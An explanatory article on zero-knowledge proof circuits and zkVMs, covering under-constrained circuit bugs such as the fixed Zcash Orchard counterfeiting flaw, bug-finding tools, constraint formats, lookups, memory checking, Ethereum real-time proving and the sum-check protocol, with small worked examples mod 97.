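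Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 flaws in zkSNARK software, reported between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those left a circuit under-constrained. Mistakes in translating the program's logic into constraints caused 34 of the circuit flaws, missing constraints on inputs caused 25, and values that were assigned but never constrained caused 14. Most of the reports came from security audits, so the figures show which faults are most common among those auditors find but don't measure what share of circuits has one. A tool by Takahashi and colleagues gives a rough idea of that share. It found 85 bugs in 452 Circom circuits, 59 of them previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 39 of those. Eleven of the confirmed bugs were in a library for proving facts about hidden text. They let a prover claim to hold a string with some property, such as being a valid email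 address, without having one.

The most serious recent case involved Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. To spend a coin in its Orchard pool, the owner proves, among other things, that a secret key times a base point recorded in the coin equals another point recorded there. The real points lie on an elliptic curve, but suppose they are numbers mod 97, with a key of 4, a base of 5 and a required result of 20. The circuit multiplied in a loop, and its constraints made every pass use the same base. As GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) explains, no constraint made that base equal to the coin's. A prover with the wrong key 7 could therefore use the base 86, since 7 × 86 = 602 ≡ 20 (mod 97). Each wrong key also gave the coin a new serial number, so the owner could spend it many times without the ledger showing a repeat.

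The flaw was live from May 2022 until June 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Hornby found it while reviewing the circuit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one day after the model's release. He then used the model to help write an exploit, which produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a local test network. Zcash counts the coins that enter and leave the pool, which limits how much counterfeit money could have got out. But nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether anyone used the flaw inside the pool, because the proofs hide the evidence. Wilcox and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because experts had reviewed the circuit for years without finding the flaw. The repair to the circuit replaced a function that assigns a value with one that copies the value and adds an equality constraint.

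### Finding them

To look for missing constraints, one can write two copies of the equations with the same inputs and use a solver to search for solutions in which the outputs differ. For the neuron without its bit rule, the solver could return the outputs 3 and 0. *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Pailoor, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Picus, a tool that looks for such differing outputs. zkFuzz makes random changes to the witness generator, runs it, and reports a bug if wrong values still satisfy the constraints.

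In a later *SoK*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) tested six tools on 70 real bugs in Circom circuits, allowing ten minutes per run. When the faulty code was tested in isolation, the tools together caught 32 of the 70 bugs. On whole projects, they caught 11 of the 56 bugs whose projects still compiled. Many runs on large circuits timed out or ended in an error. The study didn't measure false alarms. In its survey of 48 practitioners, 70% of those who answered the question said that tools cover under-constrained circuits adequately. That seems hard to reconcile with 11 out of 56, although the practitioners were counting language models as tools, and the six tested were conventional programs.

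A newer method, from Singh's *Jacobian Diagnostics for Under-Constrained Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2026), tries to avoid the slow search for a second solution. It starts from one known solution and uses linear algebra on the derivatives of the equations to check whether any hidden value can vary around that solution. In the neuron without its bit rule, raising d₀ by 2 and lowering d₁ by 1 leaves the total at 11, so these values can vary. Singh distinguishes the absence of such variation from having only one solution. In the faulty halving circuit, the test finds no variation at y = 3 and b = 1, but there is another solution at y = 9.

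A circuit can also allow exactly one output for every input, but the wrong one. To rule that out, someone has to write down what the circuit should compute and prove that it does. After the Orchard disclosure, the security firm zkSecurity did this for the repaired circuit in Lean, the proof-checking language. Its *Audit of Zcash* (2026) describes the proofs, which cover both soundness and completeness. The weak point is the translation into Lean, which people and language models did by hand, so the proofs might apply to a slightly different circuit from the one Zcash runs. In one example from the audit, a Zcash hash circuit leaves part of its output unconstrained when the message is empty. This flaw didn't appear in the Lean version, which accepted only non-empty messages. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so the flaw doesn't affect it.

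Axiom, which develops the OpenVM virtual machine, instead extracts the Lean model from the production code, but this requires trusting the extraction software. *A Proof-Producing Compiler for Blockchain Applications* (Avigad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) extends a compiler so that programmers can prove in Lean that its compiled code meets a specification.

A simpler approach is for the compiler to derive every constraint from the computation, which would prevent mismatches between the two. The language Noir can do this, but Takahashi and colleagues report that the resulting circuits have 3 to 300 times as many constraints. Many Noir projects therefore switch to a mode in which programmers write constraints by hand, which makes mismatches possible again.

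### Constraint formats

Proof systems differ in the equations they accept. The oldest of the three main formats is the **rank-1 constraint system** (R1CS). Each constraint sets the product of two weighted sums of variables equal to a third weighted sum. Additions need no constraints of their own because they fit into these sums. The neuron needs seven constraints, one for each multiplication in the table, because the two addition-only rows can be substituted into the others. Higher powers have to be split into single multiplications. The compiler in *Certifying Zero-Knowledge Circuits with Refinement Types* (2023) turns x = y × y × y into z = y × y and x = y × z, where z is a new variable.

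**Custom gates** relax this limit. The prover's values fill a table, and the circuit's designer chooses formulas, called gates, that apply to particular rows. This format is usually called Plonkish, after the proof system Plonk. A gate could compute the neuron's whole sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + 1, in a single row. Extra columns switch each gate on or off, and copy constraints force cells in different rows to be equal. Orchard uses this format and was missing a copy constraint. zkSecurity also warns that if a programmer miscounts by one when switching a gate on, the cells in the missed row are unconstrained, which again doesn't affect an honest prover.

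The third format is the **execution-trace table**, also called an algebraic intermediate representation (AIR). Each row holds the state of the computation at one step, and the same equations connect every row to the next. For the neuron's sum, the rule could be *next total = total + weight × input*, with the total starting at the bias:

| Weight | Input | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| −2 | 5 | 13 |
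| – | – | 3 |

The same equation would work for a neuron with a million inputs. This makes the format compact for repetitive computations but awkward for a program whose steps all differ.

The cryptographer David Wong treats all three formats as rules about an execution-trace table, which has one column in R1CS and as many as the designer wants in the other two. *Customizable constraint systems for succinct arguments* (Setty, Thaler and Wahby, 2023) defines a more general format that can express all three without overhead. The choice of format affects the number of constraints and which proof systems can use them, but not which programs can be expressed as circuits.

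### Looking answers up in a table

Five of the neuron's seven multiplications go on max(0, s). A **lookup** replaces them with a fixed table. It is a constraint saying that a value, or a pair of values, appears somewhere in that table. Here the table lists all 16 pairs (s, max(0, s)) for s from −8 to 7:

(−8, 0), (−7, 0), …, (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), …, (7, 7)

The circuit only has to require that (s, y) is in the table, so it needs no bits. The table contains the correct pair (3, 3) but not the false pair (3, 0). It also enforces the range of s, since it has no row for s = 20. Any function with few enough possible inputs can have a table, including functions that are hard to write as equations, such as a rounded exponential. But tables grow quickly with the size of the inputs, and one for the XOR of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 rows.

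The circuit still has to check that the pair is in the table without comparing it with every row. A popular method, called LogUp, uses an identity between sums of reciprocals:

Σᵢ 1/(α − aᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ)

The aᵢ are the values the circuit looks up, the tⱼ are the values in the table, and mⱼ is the number of times the circuit looks up row j. If every aᵢ is in the table, the two sides have the same terms, with repeated ones collected on the right. If some aᵢ isn't in the table, its term normally has nothing to cancel it, and the sides agree for only a few values of α. The verifier picks α at random after the prover has committed to the aᵢ and mⱼ. If the table holds pairs, a second random number β is used to combine each pair (s, y) into the single value s + βy.

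Suppose β = 10 and α = 40. The pair (3, 3) becomes 33, so the left side is 1/(40 − 33) = 1/7 = 14 mod 97. The prover claims that the circuit used the row (3, 3) once, so the right side is also 14. If the prover tries (3, 0) instead, the pair becomes 3, and the left side is 1/37 = 21 instead of 14. If the prover knew α and β in advance, it could claim to have used the row (3, 3) fifty times, because 50 × 14 = 700 = 21. This is why it has to commit to the counts before it learns α and β. With β = 10, a false pair passes for at most 16 of the 97 possible values of α, one for each row of the table. That chance is far too high in practice, but it is negligible in a field with at least 2¹²⁸ elements.

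The counts can wrap around. If a prover looked up the false pair 97 times, the left side would contain 97/(α − 3), which is zero mod 97, so the false lookups would vanish. A large field makes this impossible in practice, but some proof systems use small fields for speed. Soukhanov (2025), in *Logup*, notes that the standard method needs an additional safeguard against overflow in the numerators, and proposes a variant for small tables that avoids it.

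Older lookup methods multiplied terms together, while LogUp adds them and needs only a running sum down the trace, according to the Miden virtual machine's documentation. *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023) describes a version in which the prover can look up many columns of values in a one-column table and commit to only one extra column, which holds the counts. Lookups make circuits simpler, but the lookup method must also be correct. Kolozyan and colleagues found that almost nobody has formally verified this part of any zero-knowledge virtual machine.

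### Languages and compilers

Some tools expect the programmer to design the circuit, while others accept something closer to ordinary code.

| Tool | Accepts | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Circom | circuits in its own language | R1CS and a witness generator |
| gnark | circuits written in Go | R1CS or gates for Plonk |
| halo2 | circuits written in Rust | a table with custom gates |
| Noir | programs in its own language | an intermediate format for several proof systems |
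| CirC | programs in several languages | constraints for several proof systems |
| zkLLVM | C++, Rust or Go code | constraints in several formats |
| Cairo | programs in its own language | machine code for a purpose-built processor |

*zkGen*, by Lauinger, Ernstberger and Steinhorst, starts from something even closer to the statement. It generates gnark circuits from a short policy file that names the hidden value, the comparison to make and the cryptography that protects the value. For a check on a number inside encrypted web traffic, 22 lines of policy replace 957 lines of circuit code. The tool stops with an error if a policy could leak the hidden value, for example by testing whether that value equals a public one.

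Most of these tools produce a new circuit for each program. Cairo's constraints describe its processor instead, so the same constraints can check any program compiled for that processor.

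## One set of equations for every program

Cryptographers use "universal" in three senses. A zero-knowledge proof method is universal if it works for every NP statement. Goldreich and colleagues showed that such a method exists, but theirs builds a new graph for each statement. Public parameters are universal if one trusted setup serves every circuit up to some size, although each program may still need its own circuit. A **universal compiler** produces a single circuit that takes any program within a size and time bound as input and checks it.

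A single circuit helps most when the proof system needs a separate trusted setup for each circuit. A company that proves a new program every week would have to find someone its clients trust to run a new setup each time. With one circuit for all its programs, it needs only one setup.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues built the first universal compiler. It takes three limits, ℓ, n and T, and outputs a circuit for statements of this form:

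*program P, with at most ℓ instructions, accepts the public input x, of at most n words, together with some secret input w, within T steps.*

The circuit depends only on ℓ, n and T. P and x are public, and the prover supplies w along with a record of the whole run.

### A processor as a circuit

The programs run on vnTinyRAM, a simple processor that exists only as a specification. Its 32-bit version has 16 registers, a counter that holds the address of the next instruction, and a one-bit flag. Together these hold 545 bits. The processor reads x from one tape and w from another. Ben-Sasson and colleagues adapted GCC, a standard C compiler, to produce machine code for it.

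The prover runs the program and records the processor's state at every step. For each pair of neighbouring states, the circuit contains a copy of the same **transition circuit**, which checks that the instruction turns the first state into the second. For example, if the instruction adds register 3 to register 5, register 5 must then hold the sum, the program counter must point to the next instruction, and the other registers must stay the same. The instruction that will run at step 700 isn't known when the circuit is built, so every copy must be able to check every instruction. Each copy has 1,114 gates in the 32-bit version, where a gate multiplies two weighted sums, as in R1CS.

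The transition circuit does not check that the instruction is the one the program has at that address, or that a value loaded from memory is correct.

TinyRAM, an earlier design from the same group, provided instructions by writing the whole program into every copy of the transition circuit. With 10,000 instructions, this adds about 10,000 gates to every step, and a new program needs a new circuit. In vnTinyRAM, the program sits in memory with its data, as in an ordinary computer (the "vn" stands for von Neumann, after whom this arrangement is named). Fetching an instruction is another memory read, so the memory check covers it too. Each run begins with a boot phase that stores the program in memory one instruction at a time, so the program's length adds to the circuit's size once instead of at every step.

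The table gives the number of gates per step in the 16-bit versions, for runs of about a million steps.

| Instructions in the program | TinyRAM | vnTinyRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,872 | 1,368 |
| 10,000 | 10,872 | 1,371 |
| 100,000 | 100,872 | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,872 | 1,694 |

Because vnTinyRAM treats code as data, a program can also write new code and run it. A short public program could copy a secret program from w into memory, check its hash and jump to it. The proof would then hide the secret program as well, except for the limits on its size and running time.

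### Checking memory by sorting

A circuit can check memory if it is given a full copy at every step, but a run of T steps with S memory cells would then need at least T × S gates. Another way is to keep memory in a Merkle tree and check a path at every access. One system that did this for about a billion cells needed 140,000 gates for each load and 280,000 for each store.

vnTinyRAM instead uses the same method as Cheesecloth, with a second list of the memory accesses sorted by address and then by time. Suppose a program writes 5 to address 2, writes 7 there, and later reads address 2. Before the read, it also writes 9 to address 6.

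| In order of time | Sorted by address |
|---|---|
| step 1: write 5 to address 2 | step 1: write 5 to address 2 |
| step 2: write 7 to address 2 | step 2: write 7 to address 2 |
| step 3: write 9 to address 6 | step 4: read 7 from address 2 |
| step 4: read 7 from address 2 | step 3: write 9 to address 6 |

In the sorted list, the read comes straight after the latest write to the same address, so the circuit only has to compare neighbouring entries. When two neighbours have the same address and the second is a read, their values must match, and here both are 7. When the address changes, the second entry is the first access to a new address, so if it is a read, it must return 0, the starting value of unused memory.

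A cheating prover might want the program to read the old value, 5. If the prover changes the read to 5, the values of "write 7" and "read 5" don't match. If it moves "write 5" below "write 7" in the sorted list, step 2 comes before step 1, so the time-order check fails. But if it leaves "write 7" out of the sorted list, every comparison succeeds. So the circuit must also check that both lists contain the same entries.

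For this, vnTinyRAM uses a **routing network**, a fixed arrangement of switches. Each switch either passes two entries straight through or swaps them. The prover chooses the settings, but the output always contains the same entries as the input. The circuit only has to check that every setting is 0 or 1 and that the output is the sorted list. Five switches can put four entries in any order, and N entries need slightly fewer than N log₂ N switches.

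Each step accesses memory twice, once for its instruction and once for data. The boot phase adds one access for each instruction and each word of public input. This makes ℓ + n + 2T entries to sort, and the number of gates in the whole circuit is

O((ℓ + n + T) log(ℓ + n + T)),

which means that it grows no faster than in proportion to this expression. Of the 1,371 gates per step for a program of 10,000 instructions, about 777 are in the transition circuit, 424 compare neighbours in the sorted list, and 169 do the routing. Loading the program adds less than half a gate per step.

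### What the first universal compiler cost

Checking one of the 288-byte proofs takes about 5 milliseconds when the public input is short. Here the public input includes the program, and reading it raises the time to 19 milliseconds for 2,000 instructions and 61 milliseconds for 10,000. A verifier who expects many proofs about the same program can read the program once in advance.

Making a proof takes about 100 milliseconds per step on one core of a desktop computer. The longest runs Ben-Sasson and colleagues tested had 32,000 steps, and at that rate the proof takes about 53 minutes. The same computer could execute that many simple instructions in roughly ten microseconds. Setup for runs of this length takes nearly two hours and gives the prover about 18 GB of parameters to store, but it only has to happen once.

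Generality adds especially many gates for simple, regular programs. To multiply two 10 × 10 matrices, a compiler that built a circuit for this one program needed 1,100 gates, while vnTinyRAM needed about 10 million. But vnTinyRAM can need fewer gates when a program's memory accesses depend on its data. Suppose a program follows a long chain of pointers through a table, in which each entry gives the position of the next. A circuit without random-access memory has to scan the whole table for each pointer, which takes about two million gates if the table has a million entries. Once the table is in memory, vnTinyRAM follows a pointer in four steps, or about 8,000 gates.

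### How a zkVM works in late 2026

zkSecurity's *Projects That Shaped Modern zkVMs* explains that the circuits inside a zkVM still implement a single loop that reads and executes each instruction. Most zkVMs now run programs for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, so programmers can write in Rust, C++ or Go and use existing compilers. *SoK: Understanding zkVM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into three layers. The instruction set determines what the trace looks like, the virtual machine runs the program and organises the constraints into modules, and the proof system turns the result into a proof.

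The modules are the main change from vnTinyRAM, whose transition circuit must be able to handle any instruction at every step. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (Takahashi, Jana and Yang, 2026) gives a simplified example with three tables. The main table has a row for each step. If a step adds 3 and 1 to get 4, a lookup requires the triple (3, 1, 4) to appear in an addition table, where every row must satisfy a + b = c. Another lookup requires the instruction to appear at the right address in a table that holds the program. With a separate table for each kind of operation, division adds little work to the proof when a program rarely divides.

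The arithmetic takes some care because a finite field doesn't behave like a 32-bit processor. Some zkVMs use a prime of about 2³¹ for speed, so one field element can't hold every 32-bit number. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to split each number into bytes. If the lowest bytes of two numbers are 200 and 100, the prover writes their sum, 300, as 44 with a carry of 1 into the next byte. A lookup checks that 44 is between 0 and 255.

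Today's programs also run for far longer than 32,000 steps. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, has zkVM requirements that cover runs of up to a billion instructions. The zkVM cuts such a run into segments, proves each one separately, and combines the proofs. Each segment must start with the registers and memory that the previous one ended with. Many graphics processors (GPUs) can work on different segments at once.

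Hashes and signatures would still be slow, since a single one can take thousands of ordinary instructions. A zkVM can speed them up with **precompiles**, which are circuits built for particular operations. A program that needs a SHA-256 hash calls the precompile instead of computing the hash one instruction at a time, and constraints ensure that the main run uses the precompile's result. Succinct, the company that makes the zkVM SP1, presents precompiles as a way to speed up almost any bottleneck. However, someone has to design and check each precompile, which is some of the work that a universal circuit was meant to avoid.

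### Proving Ethereum blocks in real time

Ethereum is the most demanding public test of zkVM speed. The computers that validate its blockchain currently re-execute every transaction in each new block. They could instead check a proof that the block is valid. A new block arrives every 12 seconds, and sending data across the network takes time, so the Ethereum Foundation (2025) defined real-time proving as proving at least 99% of blocks within 10 seconds. It also wants proofs under 300 KiB with 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ operations, though it will accept 100 bits at first.

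The amount of hardware needed has fallen quickly. In the table below, the 2025 result for Succinct's SP1 Hypercube comes from The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM 'SP1 Hypercube,' claims real-time Ethereum proving*. Axiom reported the results for a preview of OpenVM 2.1, which it doesn't yet recommend for production. ZKsync announced the Airbender Prime result in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

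| System | GPUs | Blocks tested | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 Hypercube | 200 (RTX 4090) | 10,000 | 93% within 12 s |
| OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 (RTX 5090) | 7,200 | 99% within 9.7 s, average 5.0 s |
| OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 16 (RTX 5090) | 7,200 | 99% within 3.7 s, average 2.4 s |
| Airbender Prime | 1 (RTX PRO 6000) | 7,200 | 99% within 10 s, all within 12 s |

The developers chose different blocks and GPUs, so the table can't be used to rank the systems, but those differences couldn't plausibly explain the whole drop from 200 GPUs to one. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that costs also fell 45-fold in nine months (a zkEVM is a zkVM for Ethereum's own transactions). ZKsync advertises proofs for as little as $0.0001 per transfer.

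For programs in general, a more useful measure is the number of processor cycles a zkVM can prove per second. ZKsync reported in 2025 that Airbender, on one H100 GPU, proved 21.8 million cycles per second for the first layer of proofs, or 8.5 million including the work of combining them. The second figure is about 850,000 times the rate of vnTinyRAM's prover, which managed about ten steps per second, though the hardware, instruction sets and proof systems all differ. At 8.5 million cycles per second, proving a billion cycles takes about two minutes, while an ordinary processor runs them in under a second.

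Ethereum doesn't rely on these proofs yet. In October 2026, an Ethereum Foundation engineer was testing OpenVM on Sepolia, one of Ethereum's test networks. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that the trial used 16 GPUs and had produced more than 36,000 proofs. The engineer said validators should keep re-executing blocks and shouldn't use the proofs to decide which blocks to accept.

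### Whether a zkVM hides its inputs

Ethereum's blocks are public, so a proof about one doesn't need to hide anything. It only needs to be short, quick to check and sound. Developers built many zkVMs for this kind of work, and despite the "zk" in the name, many don't hide a program's inputs by default.

This is possible because soundness and secrecy are separate properties. The verifier's random checks reveal some values computed from the trace, which can carry information about the secret input. A zero-knowledge proof has to mask these values with extra randomness. This masking can add a lot of work, as it did when Wang and colleagues ran a Lean checker in a zkVM.

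Developers don't agree on whether secrecy is part of the definition of a zkVM. Vac's *zkVM explorations* includes privacy among its criteria for a true zkVM. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a zkVM as a system that makes a short proof that a program ran and produced a given output, and doesn't mention hidden inputs. Anyone with secret data therefore has to check whether the zkVM produces zero-knowledge proofs in the mode they plan to use. They can't infer from speed records for public blocks how long a zero-knowledge proof would take.

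A zero-knowledge proof can still reveal roughly how often the program added, divided or hashed if the verifier learns the sizes of the tables. Padding every table to a fixed size would hide this but add work.

### Bugs that let false claims pass

When all programs share one circuit, experts can concentrate on checking that circuit, but a mistake in it can affect every program. The mistake may be a **soundness bug**, which lets a cheating prover get a false claim accepted, or a **completeness bug**, which prevents an honest prover from proving a true claim.

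Wen and colleagues collected 37 known bugs from six RISC-V zkVMs, including 28 soundness bugs. One, in OpenVM, affected instructions that add a fixed number to a register. RISC-V stores such a number in 12 bits, so −1 becomes 4,095. The circuit split this into a low byte and an upper part, since 4,095 = 255 + 15 × 256. The upper part is four bits long, so it should be at most 15, but the circuit accepted any byte. A cheating prover could replace the 15 with 31, and the processor would appear to have added 8,191 instead. As with the neuron without its bit rule, the equations didn't restrict a value to its valid range.

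Memory checks are another weak point. In the zkVM RISC Zero, a prover could make a read return any value by adding entries to the memory check that cancelled each other out. One of the bugs Wen and colleagues found themselves was in a zkVM that checked the order of memory accesses modulo the field's prime, so the access times could wrap around and a false order could pass.

The extra code for expensive operations can also be unsound. In July 2026, zkSecurity reported that its AI auditor had found a critical flaw in how OpenVM checked pairings, which are operations on elliptic curves used in some signatures and short proofs. The program accepted a hint from the prover without checking it fully, so a prover could make any false pairing equation pass. OpenVM's developers have fixed the flaw.

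To look for such flaws, Wen and colleagues listed 60 conditions that any RISC-V zkVM of the type they studied must enforce, mostly for corner cases such as division by zero. Their tool, BEAK, generates programs that reach these cases, changes the prover's values there, and checks whether the constraints still hold. If they do, BEAK produces a complete proof and runs the zkVM's own verifier on it. It reports a soundness bug only if the verifier accepts the proof.

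BEAK found 16 of the 28 known soundness bugs and all nine completeness bugs. An earlier tool, Arguzz, found five of these 37 bugs in the same time. BEAK found all 11 of OpenVM's known bugs but only two of SP1's nine, so a clean result for SP1 would be weak evidence that it has no bugs. The bugs BEAK missed either require several values to change together or are in parts that only one zkVM has.

BEAK also found 14 new bugs in four of the six zkVMs, and the developers have fixed all of them. Wen and colleagues say some allowed forged proofs and others caused crashes, but they don't say how many of each.

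### Bugs that block true claims

zkvmBlast, the tool that Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore built at zkSecurity, uses **differential testing**. It runs the same program on several zkVMs and a trusted RISC-V simulator, and looks for disagreements. By August 2026, it had found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, none of which let a false claim pass.

Three of the seven were completeness bugs, and two of these involved the same RISC-V rule. The register x0 always holds zero, and a processor discards anything a program writes there. Suppose a program adds 7 and 3 and writes the result to x0. In SP1 and Pico, one part of the circuit required the result to be 10 and another required x0 to be 0. No values could satisfy both, so the prover couldn't prove a valid run. Wen and colleagues found the opposite fault in three other places, in Pico, OpenVM and RISC Zero, where x0 could hold a nonzero value.

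The other four were errors in running the program. For example, the version of RISC-V that these zkVMs use requires a program to stop if it jumps to an address that isn't a multiple of four, but SP1, Pico and OpenVM carried on. In every case, the prover or the verifier later rejected the run, so no false proof was accepted, but the error messages gave little hint of the cause. OpenVM reported that the proof was complete before its verifier rejected it.

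zkvmBlast found no new soundness bugs, but this is only weak evidence that there are none. To find one, a tool has to imitate a dishonest prover, and zkvmBlast can do this for only three of the zkVMs it tests. zkSecurity checked this part of the tool on the known RISC Zero memory bug, and the tool detected it.

Nobody can use a completeness bug to prove anything false, but an attacker could still use one to do harm. If Ethereum required a proof for every block, the attacker could send a transaction that triggers the bug. Every computer could execute the block correctly, but no honest prover could prove it, so the chain might stop.

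### What testing and formal verification cover

The simplest check is to run standard tests of the instruction set. The Ethereum Foundation's *Track Progress* shows that the zkVMs LambdaVM, OpenVM and ZisK each passed all 72 tests in September 2026. Such tests only check that honest runs give the right results, so they can't reveal a soundness bug. They can also miss other bugs. zkSecurity notes that a widely used RISC-V test suite covers none of the kinds of bug that zkvmBlast found.

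ZEBRA, the tool by Takahashi, Jana and Yang, can sometimes rule bugs out. It relies on the principle that, for a given program and input, exactly one trace should satisfy the constraints, apart from harmless differences such as empty rows. If no trace does, an honest prover can't produce a proof, and if two different traces do, a cheating prover can choose the wrong one. ZEBRA distinguishes these cases by narrowing ranges of possible values instead of trying every value. When a program adds 3 and 1, the result could at first be any number in the field, but correct constraints narrow the range to 4. In a faulty circuit, both 4 and 7 might remain. If a range doesn't narrow enough, ZEBRA splits it and examines the parts separately.

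The same method also works when the inputs are ranges, so ZEBRA can certify a limited region of inputs at once. In tests on five zkVMs, it found 11 new flaws, some of which allowed forged proofs. Developers have confirmed six and fixed three. Takahashi, Jana and Yang outline how certificates for separate regions might combine into a guarantee for all inputs, but they haven't implemented it.

Formal verification can already cover every input to an instruction. The Ethereum Foundation is funding an effort to verify whole zkVMs against the RISC-V specification, with a target of 2027. So far, the work has mostly dealt with soundness, typically by proving that if the constraints for an instruction hold, the processor carried out that instruction correctly. Succinct and the engineering company Nethermind have proved this for the core instructions of SP1 Hypercube.

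They did not prove completeness, because it also depends on the code that fills in the prover's values. SP1 turned out to have a completeness bug. One RISC-V jump instruction clears the lowest bit of its target address, so a program may validly give it an odd address. SP1's prover crashed on such a jump, or the verifier rejected its proof. The soundness theorem was still correct, since it only covered proofs that the verifier accepts. Differential testing is well suited to finding completeness bugs, and zkvmBlast has found the same kind in Pico.

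BEAK and ZEBRA both assume that the cryptographic proof system works. BEAK looks for faults in the constraints and in how the zkVM runs a program. ZEBRA looks only for faults in the constraints, not for bugs in the compiler or in the software that runs the program, makes the proof and checks it. Correct constraints don't help if the verifier accepts a proof that doesn't satisfy them.

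## Turning equations into a short proof

The second half of the compiler, the proof system, lets the verifier check the trace by reading only a few numbers. Reading the whole trace and testing every constraint would take longer than running the program and would reveal the witness. The proof system relies on the fact that two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points.

### One polynomial for a whole column

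The trace of the neuron has weights 3 and −2, inputs 4 and 5, and running totals 1, 13 and 3. If the rows are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the prover can find a polynomial, mod 97, that passes through each column:

- weights: w(X) = 3 − 5X
- inputs: x(X) = 4 + X
- totals: t(X) = 1 + 23X − 11X²

For example, t(0) = 1, t(1) = 13 and t(2) = 3. The rule "next total = total + weight × input" now says that the polynomial

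C(X) = t(X + 1) − t(X) − w(X) × x(X)

is zero at X = 0 and X = 1. A polynomial is zero at both points exactly when it is a multiple of X(X − 1), and here C(X) = 5X(X − 1). The prover commits to w, x, t and the quotient, 5. The verifier then picks a random point, say 10, and asks for w(10) = 50, x(10) = 14, t(10) = 4 and t(11) = 87. From these it computes C(10) = 87 − 4 − 50 × 14 = 62, which matches 5 × 10 × 9 = 450 = 62.

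Suppose a cheating prover changes the last total from 3 to 4. Then C(1) is 1 instead of 0, so C isn't a multiple of X(X − 1), and no quotient can make the two sides equal everywhere. With a constant quotient, the two sides agree at no more than two of the 97 points. For a trace with a million rows, they have degree up to about two million. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the false trace passes with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁷, and the verifier still reads only a few values.

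### The sum-check protocol

Many recent systems use **sum-check** instead of dividing polynomials. This protocol proves the sum of a polynomial's values over all 0/1 settings of its variables. For example, g(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab, again mod 97, has the four values 0, 2, 3 and 6, which sum to 11.

In the first round, the prover replaces a with the variable X, sums g over b = 0 and b = 1, and sends the result, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 3. The verifier checks that the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 11. It then picks a random challenge, 5, and computes the line's value there, 28. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 28, a claim with one fewer variable. The prover sends g(5, X) = 8X + 10, and the verifier checks that this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 28. The verifier then picks the challenge 7, and the claim becomes g(5, 7) = 66, which it can check directly.

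The table shows the same exchange with a prover who claims that the sum is 12.

| | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 11 | 12 |
| First line | 5X + 3 | 6X + 3 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Its value at the challenge 5 | 28 | 33 |
| Second line | 8X + 10 | 9X + 12 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 18 = 28 | 12 + 21 = 33 |
| Its value at the challenge 7 | 66 | 75 |
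| Actual value of g(5, 7) | 66 | 66, **fails** |

The cheating prover can't send the true line 5X + 3, because its values add up to 11. Any false line agrees with the true one at no more than one point. Here 6X + 3 and 5X + 3 agree only at X = 0, and 9X + 12 and 8X + 10 agree only at X = 95. Unless one of the challenges hits such a point, the prover is still defending a false claim at the end. The chance of a hit is at most 1/97 per round, or 2/97 in total. In general, the error is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials sent, divided by the size of the field. With 30 variables, degree 3 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, that is 90/2¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹²¹. The sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier takes part in only 30 short rounds and evaluates the polynomial once.

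To apply sum-check to constraints, the system numbers the rows in binary, so 20 variables cover about a million rows. Each row's constraint has an error, which is 0 if the constraint holds. The verifier picks random weights, and the prover uses sum-check to show that the weighted sum of the errors is 0. Without the weights, an error of 1 in one row could cancel an error of −1 in another.

### Why a matrix product is cheap to prove

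Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. A compiler that gave each one its own constraint would need 69 billion constraints for n = 4,096. Sum-check avoids this by reducing the claim that AB = C to a claim about a single number.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, r = 2 for the rows and s = 3 for the columns. Combining the rows of A with weights 1 − r = −1 and r = 2 gives (5, 6). Combining the columns of B with weights 1 − s = −2 and s = 3 gives (8, 10). If the product is right, then combining both the rows and the columns of C with these weights must give

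5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100 = 3 (mod 97),

and it does. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, C would have given 9.

The right-hand side is a sum of n products, so the prover can use sum-check on it. The two combined vectors become the lines 5 + X and 8 + 2X, and the prover sends their product, 2X² + 18X + 40. Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add to 100. If the challenge is 4, the claim becomes 9 × 16 = 144 = 47 (mod 97), and the verifier needs only the 9 derived from A and the 16 derived from B.

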